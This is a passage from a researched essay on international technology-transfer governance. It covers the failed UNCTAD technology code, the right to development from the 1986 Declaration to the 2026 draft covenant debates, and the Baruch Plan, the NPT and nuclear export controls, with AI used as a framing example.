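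This is how the clauses in UNCTAD's 1985 document would apply, before considering the introductory paragraphs:

| Condition | Group of 77 | Group B | Group D | President's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the German motors | Should go | Should go only if the restriction is "undue" | Should go | Should go |
| No exports | Should go entirely | May stay for Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire, and for Togo while the know-how is secret | May stay for Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire | May stay for Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire |
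| Hand back improvements | Should go | Should go | Should go | Should go |

The Group of 77 wanted to prohibit the condition on improvements if it was exclusive *or* unpaid. The other texts left out the word "or", so they would prohibit the condition only if it was both, or if the seller was abusing a dominant position. If the German company paid a fair fee for exclusive rights, the factory would still lose control of its own inventions, but only the Group of 77's text would prohibit the arrangement.

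The introductory paragraphs would then set the test for whether a listed practice was objectionable in a particular case. Group B wanted to judge this by harm to competition. If twenty other manufacturers already sell pumps in Togo, keeping one small Ghanaian factory out will barely affect prices there, so the export ban could stand. The Group of 77 wanted to consider harm to the buyer's country as well. Ghana might lose foreign currency and the factory might never grow large enough to produce cheaply, so the same ban would probably fail this test.

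The two sides used a similar list of practices for different purposes. Joel Davidow, an American lawyer among the 1987 experts, traced most of the practices in the early drafts to Mexican and Brazilian regulations, which American and European competition decisions had influenced. But the Latin American governments used the list to strengthen local buyers and increase exports, while Western competition law treated licensing as useful and expected it to involve some restrictions.

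Group B had a reasonable argument for its competition test. Carlos Correa, an Argentine official and another of the experts, conceded that the meaning of harm to development depended on each country's philosophy of development. Companies would have struggled to predict how an official would apply a test based on such harm. But the competition test would have left a serious gap if governments applied it only through their existing laws. Sołtysiński noted that Western competition laws mostly did not cover what companies did abroad unless it had noticeable effects at home, and that some governments even encouraged export cartels. A German court might therefore have had no reason to consider pump sales in Togo.

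By 31 May 1985 the negotiators had a text that included both tests. Whether a practice was acceptable would depend on whether it harmed the buyer's development "and" competition in the market, though the text did not make clear whether a practice had to harm both to be unacceptable. According to a note by the United Nations secretariat, this was the first time the negotiators had clearly identified the criteria.

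### Parents, subsidiaries and the breakdown

The remaining problem was whether chapter 4 would apply if the German company owned the Ghanaian factory. Companies often passed technology to their own subsidiaries, so exempting such transfers would have removed a large part of the trade from the chapter.

Group B based its case for exempting restrictions between a parent and its subsidiary on the competition test. The two do not normally compete, so a restriction between them takes no competitor out of the market. Davidow added that telling a company how to run a business it owned amounted to regulating foreign investment, which had no settled international standards. Baptista replied that an exemption would invite companies to route their deals through subsidiaries. He also asked whether Western governments that called a subsidiary a local company would stop protecting it as one of their own.

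Raghavan (1985), reporting from Geneva in *United Nations*, wrote that the negotiators reached a tentative compromise after working through Thursday night. Under it, restrictions between related companies would be acceptable if they complied with the host country's laws and declared development policies. By Friday night it was clear that some Western governments would not accept the compromise. Sources in the Group of 77 named the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. At four on Saturday morning the negotiators gave up and agreed to send the matter back to the General Assembly.

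Raghavan's account of who blocked the compromise comes from one side, but the wording of the secretariat's note is consistent with it. Group B wanted the text to call restrictions between related companies appropriate, without the condition about local laws and policies. All the groups broadly accepted another paragraph providing that chapter 4 would not override national law, so subsidiaries would have had to obey Ghanaian law in any case. The Western governments apparently refused to let a government's "declared development policies" become an international standard for how a company treated its own subsidiary.

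### Consultations without a conference

The failure did not look final at the time. The General Assembly asked UNCTAD to consult governments, and in 1986 it still aimed to hold a last session in 1988. Blakeney thought the UN might be about to adopt the code.

Five of UNCTAD's six experts met in Geneva in August 1987, and Sołtysiński contributed his paper. They concluded that a test based on development alone could not win universal agreement, and recommended one based on competition. They said it followed that chapter 4 should not apply to companies under common control, though chapter 5 still would. The experts were advising the Group of 77 to concede the main points in dispute.

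Correa thought the concession worthwhile because some practices that hurt developing countries would still fail the competition test, and national laws could prohibit others. He warned that if the talks stopped, technology transfer would probably move to the world trade negotiations, where developing countries might lose what they had already won.

They did not take this advice in time. In April 1991 the Mexican ambassador Marcelo Vargas was still defending the usefulness of a code on behalf of the Group of 77 (SUNS, 1991). At UNCTAD's 1992 conference in Cartagena, governments recognised that the conditions for full agreement did not exist, and the General Assembly repeated this in December 1993. UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) recommended either formally suspending the negotiations or closing them and publishing the results.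 By then the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property had adopted the competition test, much as Correa had feared.

### Why the negotiations failed

The debt crisis is a common explanation for the code's failure. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not service its foreign debt, and many other countries soon needed help from Western lenders. Correa wrote that the oil crisis and strong growth had given developing countries a basis for bargaining in the 1970s, and that debt and stagnation had since eroded it. Many developing countries were also relaxing the controls that the code was supposed to support, in order to attract investment. But debt explains the Group of 77's failure to win the argument better than it explains the argument itself, since the blocs already held opposing positions in 1975 and the talks had slowed by the time of Mexico's announcement.

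The elections of Margaret Thatcher in 1979 and Ronald Reagan in 1980 fit the timing somewhat better. Both leaders preferred markets to international regulation of business, and both governments were on Raghavan's list of hard-liners, but so was the Netherlands. Group B had already insisted on a voluntary code since 1975. Thatcher's government was also in office in 1980, when UNCTAD's members agreed on a voluntary code for restrictive business practices. The new governments probably made compromise harder in a dispute that they had inherited. In November 1985 a conference to review the 1980 code also failed, and SUNS (1985) reported that each side blamed the other.

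Cutler found divisions within the Group of 77. Its more industrialised members hoped to export technology themselves and privately sympathised with Group B on the choice of law, but in public they supported the rest of the group. These divisions may have made the group slower to offer concessions, but they do not explain the breakdown in 1985, when its negotiators appear to have been ready to accept a compromise. Group B was also divided, since the European Community and the United States had disagreed about subsidiaries.

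Companies' control of the knowledge was probably the most basic cause of the code's failure. Blakeney cites UNCTAD figures from 1980 that put developing countries' share of the world's patents at 1 per cent. In the developing countries that had patent systems, foreigners owned 84 per cent of the patents. In 1977, American companies earned about $2.2 billion from foreign licence fees and royalties, only 8 per cent of it from developing countries. Those countries needed the technology far more than the companies needed their fees. If the talks failed, Western companies could carry on as before, so their governments had little reason to make concessions.

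### What the code would have given

Even in the Group of 77's version, the code would mainly have regulated deals that companies had chosen to make. Under chapter 5, either side could end negotiations if it saw no prospect of a satisfactory agreement. The German pump company could therefore have refused to license anything to Ghana. Blakeney similarly says that the whole programme of the 1970s relied on fairness in technology deals rather than expropriation.

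Chapter 6 went further, but its duties were weakly worded and fell on governments. Developed countries "should" give developing countries the freest possible access to technologies that were not subject to private decisions, such as the results of some public research. They should facilitate access to privately controlled technology only "to the extent practicable". They should also support laboratories and training, which would have partly met the claim to capacity. Chapter 2 recognised the requirements of national security, so the code would have been a weak basis for challenging export controls.

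Under the agreed definitions, states and international organisations counted as parties when they transferred technology commercially, so an international AI body that sold licences to its training methods could have come under the code. The list in chapter 4 included terms that stopped a buyer from starting its own research on new products, though Group B would have objected only to unreasonable ones. A licence that forbade Kenya to develop a competing model might have fallen under that clause, but a treaty in which Kenya accepted the same prohibition would not have been a commercial transfer, and the code had no rule against it.

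### What the draft influenced

The draft never took effect, but it had some influence. Sołtysiński reported in the 1980s that some states had begun to copy its agreed provisions into their own technology regulations, and companies sometimes referred to it when negotiating contracts. National rules had also influenced the draft, since those of Mexico and Brazil came before the list in chapter 4 of the draft.

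Many national laws weakened while the negotiations continued. In March 1991 the Andean countries adopted Decision 291, which kept the registration of technology contracts and the old list of objectionable terms. But UNCTAD notes that it replaced the outright prohibition with a duty on each government to keep those terms out of contracts, and gave governments more freedom to write their own rules. It also dropped Decision 24's programme for developing technology within the region.

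## The right to development from 1972 to 2026

### A lecture in Strasbourg and a treaty in Africa

While UNCTAD's members argued over licences, other diplomats and lawyers were trying to make development a human right. Much of the early thinking came from Senegal. Its former foreign minister Doudou Thiam called for such a right at the General Assembly in September 1966, according to *The prospect of an international binding treaty on the right to development* (Tadeg, 2025). In 1972 the Senegalese judge Kéba M'Baye developed the idea in a lecture in Strasbourg. He argued that development must be a human right because every other right depends on being able to live, and to live better over time. He also held powerful countries partly responsible for poverty elsewhere, because they set the terms of world trade and finance and profited from them.

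The UN Commission on Human Rights, a body of elected member governments, took up the right to development in 1977. Several delegates said they could deduce it from the UN Charter and existing human rights texts. The Commission asked for a study of the right's international side that would take the New International Economic Order into account. Subedi records that by March 1979 the Commission was calling equality of opportunity for development a prerogative of nations as well as of individuals. Because this included nations, a government could restate the economic demands of 1974 as human rights claims.

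African governments were the first to put the right in a binding treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which the Organisation of African Unity adopted in June 1981. Under Article 22, all peoples have a right to economic, social and cultural development, and states have a duty, "individually or collectively", to ensure that peoples can exercise this right. The article also refers to the equal enjoyment of the common heritage of mankind, the principle that some areas or resources belong to no state and that states should manage them for everyone's benefit. The drafters deliberately left "people" undefined. The Charter came into force in October 1986 and now binds nearly every African state. Only African states can join it, so Ghana could not use Article 22 to bring a case against the United States or China.

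### Drafting the Declaration

In 1981 the Commission on Human Rights set up a working group of fifteen government experts to study the right and propose an international text. The American expert was the sociologist Peter Berger. By January 1982 the group had agreed to prepare a declaration, but the draft was still unfinished when the ninth session ended in December 1984. By then the experts had discussed parts of the preamble and the first four articles.

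The disagreement became public on 14 March 1985. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the 56th Meeting* (1985), Senegal, whose delegate chaired the working group, had proposed a mainly procedural resolution with Belgium, the Netherlands and several African states. India objected that the proposal left out ideas important to developing countries, including equality of opportunity for nations and the link with a new economic order. The majority then amended the resolution to send the unfinished work to the General Assembly, which could adopt a declaration itself. Senegal and its co-sponsors withdrew their sponsorship, and the amended version passed by 25 votes to 10, with 6 abstentions.

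All ten opponents were industrialised countries, but several spoke well of the right itself. West Germany called it important, Australia supported the idea of a declaration but thought it too soon to go to the Assembly, and Austria wanted the right declared for both individuals and groups. Finland, Japan and Britain complained mostly that the majority was voting on something that needed consensus. The American delegate, Richard Schifter, was more dismissive. He called the result "a useless piece of paper" and said that hungry children needed food rather than more UN resolutions.

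The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 4 December 1986 by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained. Australia, Austria, France, Ireland and the Netherlands, which had opposed the Commission's resolution the year before, neither opposed the Declaration nor abstained. The Declaration also had broader support than the 1974 Charter, which sixteen states had opposed or abstained on, although Finland and Sweden had supported the Charter and abstained on the Declaration.

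Many of the same governments kept objecting for decades, so procedure cannot fully explain the remaining resistance. Li, Uribe and Danish (2022), in *Challenges and Potential to Revamp the Normative Framework*, attribute much of it to a fear that poor countries would claim aid as a legal entitlement. Rich countries also preferred to stress what each government owes its own citizens, and tended to put civil and political rights first. The three work at the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries' governments, and regard most of these worries as misunderstandings. Article 7 of the Declaration caused further friction by tying development to disarmament, a link the United States disliked enough to boycott a UN conference on it in 1987.

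### Who holds the right and who owes what

The Declaration consists of a preamble and ten articles, and the first four contain most of what a claimant would need.

| Provision | Who holds something | Who must act | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1(1) | Every human person and all peoples | Not stated | "entitled to participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development |
| Article 1(2) | Peoples | Not stated | Self-determination, and sovereignty over natural wealth |
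| Article 2(2) | Not stated | All human beings | "a responsibility for development" |
| Article 2(3) | States | The same states, for their own populations | "the right and the duty" to make national development policies |
| Article 3(1) | Not stated | States | "primary responsibility" for national and international conditions |
| Article 3(3) | Not stated | States, towards each other | "the duty to co-operate" |
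| Article 4(1) | Not stated | States, alone and together | "the duty to take steps" to formulate international policies |
| Article 4(2) | Developing countries, by implication | Not stated | Cooperation is "essential" |

Only Article 2(3) names states as holders of a right, and it ties their right to make national policy to a duty to improve the well-being of the whole population. A government that kept foreign AI revenue for its own officials could hardly claim to be exercising this right.

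The Declaration is less consistent about duties. Its preamble gives "their States" primary responsibility for creating conditions favourable to the development of peoples and individuals, so a Kenyan would look first to Kenya. Article 3(1) also gives states primary responsibility for international conditions, so the same Kenyan might have a complaint about American or Chinese policy. But states' duties to one another are to cooperate and to formulate policies, and a rich country that attends negotiations in good faith but refuses every proposal could argue that it has fulfilled them.

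The reference to the New International Economic Order is in Article 3(3), under which states have a duty to cooperate and "should" exercise their rights and duties so as to promote a new order based on sovereign equality, interdependence and mutual interest. The drafters did not cite the 1974 resolutions in this article or repeat their programme, and they wrote "a" new order rather than "the" one. The original programme had stalled by 1986, and this wording preserved the goal of a new order without committing anyone to the programme's details.

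### "Means and facilities"

The words "technology" and "science" do not appear in the Declaration. The nearest phrase is in Article 4(2), which says international cooperation is essential to provide developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities". A health minister who wanted a foreign company's vaccine process could argue that it was a means of development, and a government that wanted AI chips could argue the same. But the article does not specify who must supply the means, at what price or on what other terms, so a donor could say that it had already helped by building a road or training nurses.

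A claimant could try to fill the gap by reading "a new international economic order" in Article 3(3) as a reference to the 1974 texts and their technology provisions. This argument is weak because it links a "should" in one non-binding resolution to "shoulds" in others, and the United States opposed both the resolution containing Article 3(3) and the 1974 Charter.

The omission does not prove that states meant to exclude technology. "Means and facilities" is broad, and Li and colleagues include technology among the areas in which poor countries remain dependent. But the claim that the Declaration grants a right to technology is an interpretation. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights would be a firmer basis for such a right, because the parties to that 1966 treaty recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China is a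 party, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Can a people hold such a right, and against whom?

The American political scientist Jack Donnelly published the best-known attack on the right to development in 1985, while governments were still arguing over the draft declaration. *In Search of the Unicorn* argued that human rights belong to individuals, who need them above all against their own governments. A people can speak only through someone who claims to represent it, usually a government. If a people has a right to development, a dictator can present his plans as that right and treat a striking miner as an obstacle to it.

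Donnelly also thought that supporters confused a goal with a right. Development may be very good, and governments may act badly when they neglect it, but this does not give anyone a right to it. To establish a right, a lawyer would have to identify who can demand what from whom, and Donnelly did not find this in the texts supporters relied on.

Some sceptics came from developing countries. Yash Ghai, a Kenyan constitutional lawyer, warned in 1989 that the new right would distract from urgent abuses and help governments dominate civil society. His objection is hard to dismiss as a rich country's excuse for giving less aid.

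Sceptics who deny that a people can hold a right have the weaker case, since international law already recognises peoples' right to self-determination. Donnelly could reply that self-determination is an exception with a fairly definite content, such as independence for a colony. Nobody has defined a people's right to development as clearly.

Arjun Sengupta, an Indian economist who became the UN's independent expert on the subject in 1998, tried to supply the content. He defined the right as a right to a process in which people come to enjoy all their human rights more fully. In his notation it is a vector,

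R = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

in which each entry stands for how far people enjoy one right, such as food, schooling or free speech. The right to development advances only if at least one entry rises and none falls. If a government builds a dam that doubles farm incomes but jails the villagers who protest against it, one entry has risen and another has fallen, so the project does not count as progress towards the right.

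This rule answers much of Donnelly's worry about dictators, because a government cannot trade free speech for growth and still claim success. It also makes the right very hard to satisfy, since large projects nearly always hurt someone. And it gives no way to compare two policies that each advance some rights and set back others. Sengupta saw collective and individual rights as compatible, because individuals benefit from what a group secures.

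His answer to who owes the duty was less complete. He placed it first on a citizen's own state. For other states, he proposed "development compacts", under which a poor country would undertake specific reforms and a group of donors would promise to pay an agreed share of the cost. A compact would identify who owed what, but only because the donors had agreed to it. Donors gave the proposal little support.

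The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui, later President of the International Court of Justice, took almost the opposite view, that the right belonged much more to the state or the people than to the individual and was directed mainly at the international community. His version suits a government complaining about trade rules or chip exports far better than Sengupta's does, but it is also the most open to Donnelly's objection.

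Li and colleagues agree with Bedjaoui that the international side of the right is essential. They argue that aid is tiny compared with what countries need, and that the right is really about a fairer environment for development. On their account, a state fails its human rights obligations if it creates bad international conditions, such as through the lending policies it supports at the IMF. This duty is more plausible than an open-ended duty to give, but a claimant would still have to show which policy did the harm and which government was responsible for it.

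American diplomats have gone further than Donnelly and called the right a pretext. Li and colleagues cite a US delegate who told the Commission on Human Rights in 2003 that developing countries invoked it to excuse violations of civil and political rights, and reply that all human rights are interdependent and none ranks above the others. Some of the right's strongest supporters make this reply harder to believe. Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, asked for equal weight for different kinds of rights but also said that there would be no human rights to speak of without development.

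### The Vienna compromise

States at the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna agreed by consensus in June 1993 that the right to development was universal, inalienable and an integral part of fundamental human rights. In return, Western governments obtained a sentence stating that a lack of development "may not be invoked to justify the abridgement" of recognised human rights. The United States joined the consensus, although it had recorded its opposition to a right to development a year earlier, when the Rio Declaration was adopted.

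The next paragraph of the Vienna text addresses science, which the 1986 declaration did not mention. States affirmed everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. They also noted that some advances, including in information technology, might harm people's dignity and rights, and called for international cooperation to prevent this. The document that gave the right to development its widest support therefore already covered both the benefits and the risks of technology. The consensus shows that no government at Vienna was willing to block the right, but it was a political declaration, and governments did not have to agree on what the right would require of them.

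### The Endorois and Kenya

The clearest application of the right came from Africa, where a treaty supported it. The Endorois, a community of roughly 60,000 people, had lived for centuries around Lake Bogoria in Kenya, according to *The right to development* (2026), a UN News explainer republished by Global Issues. In the 1970s the Kenyan government turned their land into a game reserve without properly consulting them. They lost their grazing land and many of their cattle died, while the reserve earned money from tourists. After failing in the Kenyan courts, their representatives complained to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights in 2003.

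The Commission adopted its decision in November 2009, and the decision became public in 2010. The Commission accepted that the Endorois were a people, although they were a small minority within Kenya, and found that Kenya had violated Article 22 along with their rights to property, culture, religion and natural resources. It held that the right to development required both a fair process and a real improvement in people's lives, and that a failure in either was a violation. Kenya had failed in both because it had presented the reserve to the community as already decided and had not given them a fair share of the proceeds.

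The Commission used the 1986 Declaration to interpret the treaty, particularly on free and meaningful participation. It also said that food aid would not be enough and that the community's capabilities and choices had to improve. This is close to the distinction between access and capacity. The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and give the Endorois royalties from the reserve. Kenya was slow to act and set up a task force on the decision only in 2014.

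The case partly answers the sceptics, because a legal body identified a people, a duty and a breach. But the Endorois won against their own state, as Donnelly might have wished, and not against a foreign government or company. Communities can use the decision to resist governments that develop at their expense, but it offers little support to a government making claims abroad.

The Commission did once apply Article 22 between states, finding in 2003 that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had violated it when their forces occupied parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and took natural resources there. The finding shows that a people's right to development can create duties for foreign states. But those states had invaded and plundered a neighbour, and a duty not to do that is very different from a duty to share a technology. All three had also accepted the African Charter.

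### The draft covenant

Since 1998 the UN has created a working group, an independent expert, a task force, a special rapporteur and an expert mechanism for the right to development. None of them can order a state to do anything. Supporters have therefore pressed for a worldwide treaty, which a UN working group began to prepare in 2018.

The working group published drafts in January 2020 and November 2022. In July 2023 its Pakistani chair, Akram, submitted the latest version, *Draft international covenant on the right to development* (2023), to the Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission on Human Rights. Tadeg explains that the drafters changed "convention" to "covenant" to put the right on the same footing as those in the two covenants of 1966. The draft has 39 provisions, including general and specific obligations for states. It is a framework treaty, so states would settle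 many of the details in later protocols.

Tadeg supports the covenant but finds it unclear about how states would create a fairer international environment, and wants more concrete work on subjects such as intellectual property, debt and sanctions. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, considers the covenant a major step forward because it would make the right legally binding, but finds that it still relies on the abstract and aspirational language of 1986. The Dutch international lawyer Nico Schrijver thinks a new treaty would add nothing. He may well be right about the duties between states if the vague wording survives, because ratifying a promise to cooperate does not make it more specific.

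The Human Rights Council sent the draft to the General Assembly in 2023 for negotiation and adoption. In 2025 the chair of the UN's expert mechanism, Bonny Ibhawoh, said that governments were negotiating it in New York, according to GCHRAGD's *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). But the UN's special rapporteur told Tadeg that the text had not changed since July 2023. In APG23's *Joint letter to advocate for the adoption of the draft international covenant* (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations urged the Assembly to adopt the draft. The expert mechanism went through it again chapter by chapter in April 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The Assembly had not adopted the draft by the Declaration's fortieth anniversary.

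### Votes and the American position

Support for UN resolutions on the right has narrowed since 1986. On 13 November 2024 the Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, adopted that year's resolution by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions, according to the Third World Network (TWN). About 94 per cent of the states that took part in the 1986 vote supported the Declaration, while 70 per cent supported the 2024 resolution. But the 2024 resolution also took note of the draft covenant, and some governments that accept the right oppose a treaty on it. Global Policy Forum quotes one delegation in the 2024 debate that wanted to reconcile the divisions over the right but did not think a binding instrument was the way to do it.

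The trend began before the draft covenant reached the Assembly. Li and colleagues found that growing numbers of developed countries voted against such resolutions or abstained between 2001 and 2021. Japan, Denmark and Australia usually voted against. European Union members' votes varied more but became more negative. If a covenant comes into force, the states with the most technology to share are likely to be among those that do not join it.

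The United States has been the most consistent opponent of the right. Apart from Vienna, Li and colleagues name only one notable consensus that it joined, the Commission's 1998 decision to create the working group and Sengupta's post. American diplomats have long objected that the right has no agreed meaning. In July 2026 only the United States and Israel voted against a UN declaration on urban development, which passed by 148 votes to 2. According to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026), the American delegate defended sanctions as a legitimate tool of foreign policy and rejected wording on cheap finance and technology transfer to developing countries. The declaration was about cities, and the delegate had other complaints, including about climate and gender, but the vote suggests that Washington would reject a duty to transfer technology even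 in a non-binding text.

### The fortieth anniversary

World leaders marked the anniversary early, on 23 September 2026, during the General Assembly's high-level week. *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres named artificial intelligence among the new tests for development, since it could improve lives but also exclude people. China called for work on a convention and opposed unilateral sanctions and additional tariffs. Burundi, speaking for the African Group, wanted governments to put the right into practice and said countries should be able to pursue their own development paths without outside interference. António Costa, the President of the European Council, stressed democracy, the rule of law and each person's dignity and freedom. These speakers could all praise the Declaration because they were drawing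 on different parts of it.

Guterres described the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's targets for 2030) as the roadmap for fulfilling the Declaration, according to allAfrica's *Right to Development* (2026). Switzerland had made a similar point against the right's supporters in 2020, arguing that states should concentrate on the goals because they were the follow-up to the Declaration. Li and colleagues object that the goals, unlike a human right, expire in 2030, and that they do less than the right to address the causes of inequality between countries.

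China helped organise a second event in New York on 30 October with the UN human rights office and the coordinating bureau of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Sun asked for faster technology transfer to close the gap in AI. Claudia Fuentes Julio, the UN's assistant secretary-general for human rights, spoke instead about debt. According to China Daily's *UN calls for intl cooperation on right to development* (2026), she said that 3.7 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing foreign debt than on health or education. Their governments would struggle to pay for computing power even if another country offered to teach their engineers.

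On 4 December, the fortieth anniversary of the vote, the China Foundation for Human Rights Development published a report in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Report highlights right to development, calls for global cooperation* (2026). The report called for stronger monitoring and for states to finish and adopt the covenant more quickly. China has thus become one of the covenant's most prominent advocates. It is also one of the few countries with frontier AI to share, and in October it had proposed export controls on some of its AI technology.

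## Earlier plans for one international body in atomic energy and seabed mining

Governments have twice seriously considered putting one international body in charge of a whole technology or resource. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority for atomic energy, and in 1982 most states agreed on one for deep seabed mining. Several developing countries objected to parts of the atomic plan, but developing countries were the main supporters of the seabed body.

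### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how international control went from a physicist's suggestion to American policy in about two years. A government committee asked consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, to design a scheme. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, revised the scheme and presented it on 14 June 1946.

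*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the technology from the mine onwards. In Brazil, for example, the Authority would have surveyed any deposit of thorium, a metal from which reactors can make nuclear fuel, and brought the ore under its "dominion", though the exact arrangement could have varied from mine to mine. It would have managed every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and owned their output. With a licence, Brazil could have run a research reactor, made radioactive tracers and perhaps generated some power, but building its own production plant would have been an international crime.

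This was close to pooling, at least for the dangerous work. Baruch thought the monopoly would make cheating easier to detect, since inspectors who found anyone else doing dangerous work would not need to work out its purpose. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, with the sole right to study explosives, because an agency that fell behind might not recognise a new way to make a bomb. He accepted that the line between dangerous and safe activities would move as the science changed.

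Baruch offered other countries the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, an international staff, and plants spread around the world. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the control system was working and penalties were in place. No permanent member of the Security Council could have used its veto to protect a violator. Oppenheimer's version had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch's speech left open who would vote in the Authority.

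### Objections from countries with ore

Most developing countries with a vote supported the plan. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the Commission adopted its first report on 30 December. Brazil, Egypt and Mexico were among the ten in favour.

Brazil nevertheless wanted better terms. The minutes of the Brazilian National Security Council (1947) record that its delegate, Álvaro Alberto, had asked for compensation for ore, a larger quota of fuel and electricity for countries that supplied ore, priority for processing plants and reactors in Brazil, and a permanent seat on the governing body. He also wanted Brazil to be free to use any ore left after it had met its international quota, for peaceful purposes and under inspection. These demands included all four kinds of claim: access, capacity, freedom to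 develop and a say.

The council agreed that every country should accept controls against weapons, but saw no reason to give up the peaceful use of Brazilian ore when Brazil was short of coal and nobody was proposing to redistribute other countries' fuels or fertilisers. The American delegation seemed willing to grant the seat and had accepted a clause on "fair and equitable compensation". Colonel Bernardino Corrêa de Matos Netto, who headed Brazil's commission on strategic minerals, wanted the treaty itself to spell out the compensation, because Brazil was too weak to win its demands later. His reasoning applies to any weak country that joins a powerful body on the promise of later negotiations.

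India took a similar position in the General Assembly in 1948. According to a New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Indian delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, supported the plan "in substance" but rejected international ownership of atomic raw materials while oil remained in private hands. She thought inspection and control of production would be enough. The United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1948) records that El Salvador said its laws did not allow it to transfer minerals that might have other important uses, and that it shared South Africa's criticisms of the ownership proposals.

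Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky warned that the proposed atomic control body could paralyse many countries' development, and that its inspectors would learn where Soviet arms factories were. The United Nations' *Hundred and Fifty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1948) records the Yugoslav delegate's complaint that other countries would surrender mines, laboratories and factories while the United States kept its bombs. He expected the United States to control the body through its majority in the UN. Canada and Britain replied that all international cooperation required states to give up some sovereignty, and that countries such as Canada and the United States would contribute the most.

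The Assembly approved the majority plan on 4 November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. The approval had little effect without Soviet consent, and the first Soviet atomic test became public in September 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several reasons, including the superpowers' mutual mistrust and conflicting interests. They note that the American government had lost hope by mid-1946. The objections of countries such as Brazil and India did not decide the outcome.

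Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru gave the fullest statement of India's position in May 1954, when governments were discussing President Eisenhower's proposal for an international pool of nuclear material. In his speech *Control of Nuclear Energy*, he told the Indian parliament that atomic power mattered more to a country short of energy than to the United States, which had plenty of other sources. Rich countries might therefore restrict the technology without losing much. He also asked who would sit on the controlling body. If every country joined, it would be as large as the UN, but in a smaller body the great powers would be "lording it over" the rest.

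Nehru was willing to limit India's independence along with everyone else's, provided the arrangement served the common good and no group of countries dominated it. But he thought it wrong to give India's mines and raw materials to any outside authority. Equal votes would have met his concern about domination, though probably not his objection to giving up the mines.

### From ownership to Article IV

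The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a much weaker body. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material, but it does not own the world's uranium or forbid countries from building nuclear plants. Each member has one vote at its annual conference, but a smaller Board of Governors makes many of the important decisions. The Board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading ones in each region, which helped India and Brazil hold seats almost continuously.

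The sharpest dispute at the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute was over safeguards, the inspections and other checks against military use, according to a report in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents in Washington. After widespread criticism, the drafters removed a power to authorise each use of the fissionable by-products of Agency projects. In a statement found in another document at the archive, India called fissionable material the "life blood" of many countries' future economies. India had moved from objecting to foreign ownership to objecting to close foreign supervision.

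The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divided its members into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the least developed countries hoped in return for disarmament measures, protection from nuclear threats, and real help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Brazil and India stressed that the treaty discriminated between states. Brazil saw it as an "affront to Brazilian sovereignty", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

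The first paragraph of Article IV of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* protects a freedom to develop. Nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with the treaty's rules against weapons. The second paragraph supports claims to access and capacity. Members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those in a position to do so must also help develop peaceful uses, especially in countries without nuclear weapons and with the needs of developing areas in mind.

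Developing countries had pressed for this reassurance. When the General Assembly debated the finished treaty in May 1968, its supporters rewrote their draft resolution in response to "widespread concern" about peaceful uses of nuclear energy, according to the United Nations record. They added a paragraph expressing the conviction that signatories could carry out such work and acquire the material for it.

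Countries joined the treaty slowly. The *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, counts 97 parties at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990. By 1995 India, Israel and Pakistan were the only countries with nuclear capabilities but without a legally binding commitment against proliferation. Most developing countries had by then accepted inspections by an agency they did not control and a permanent ban on nuclear weapons, under a treaty that let five countries keep theirs.

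### Export controls

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, but the test showed suppliers how easily peaceful technology could serve a military programme. Seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published export guidelines in 1978 and later grew to 48 governments. Its members agreed to demand safeguards and to show restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel.

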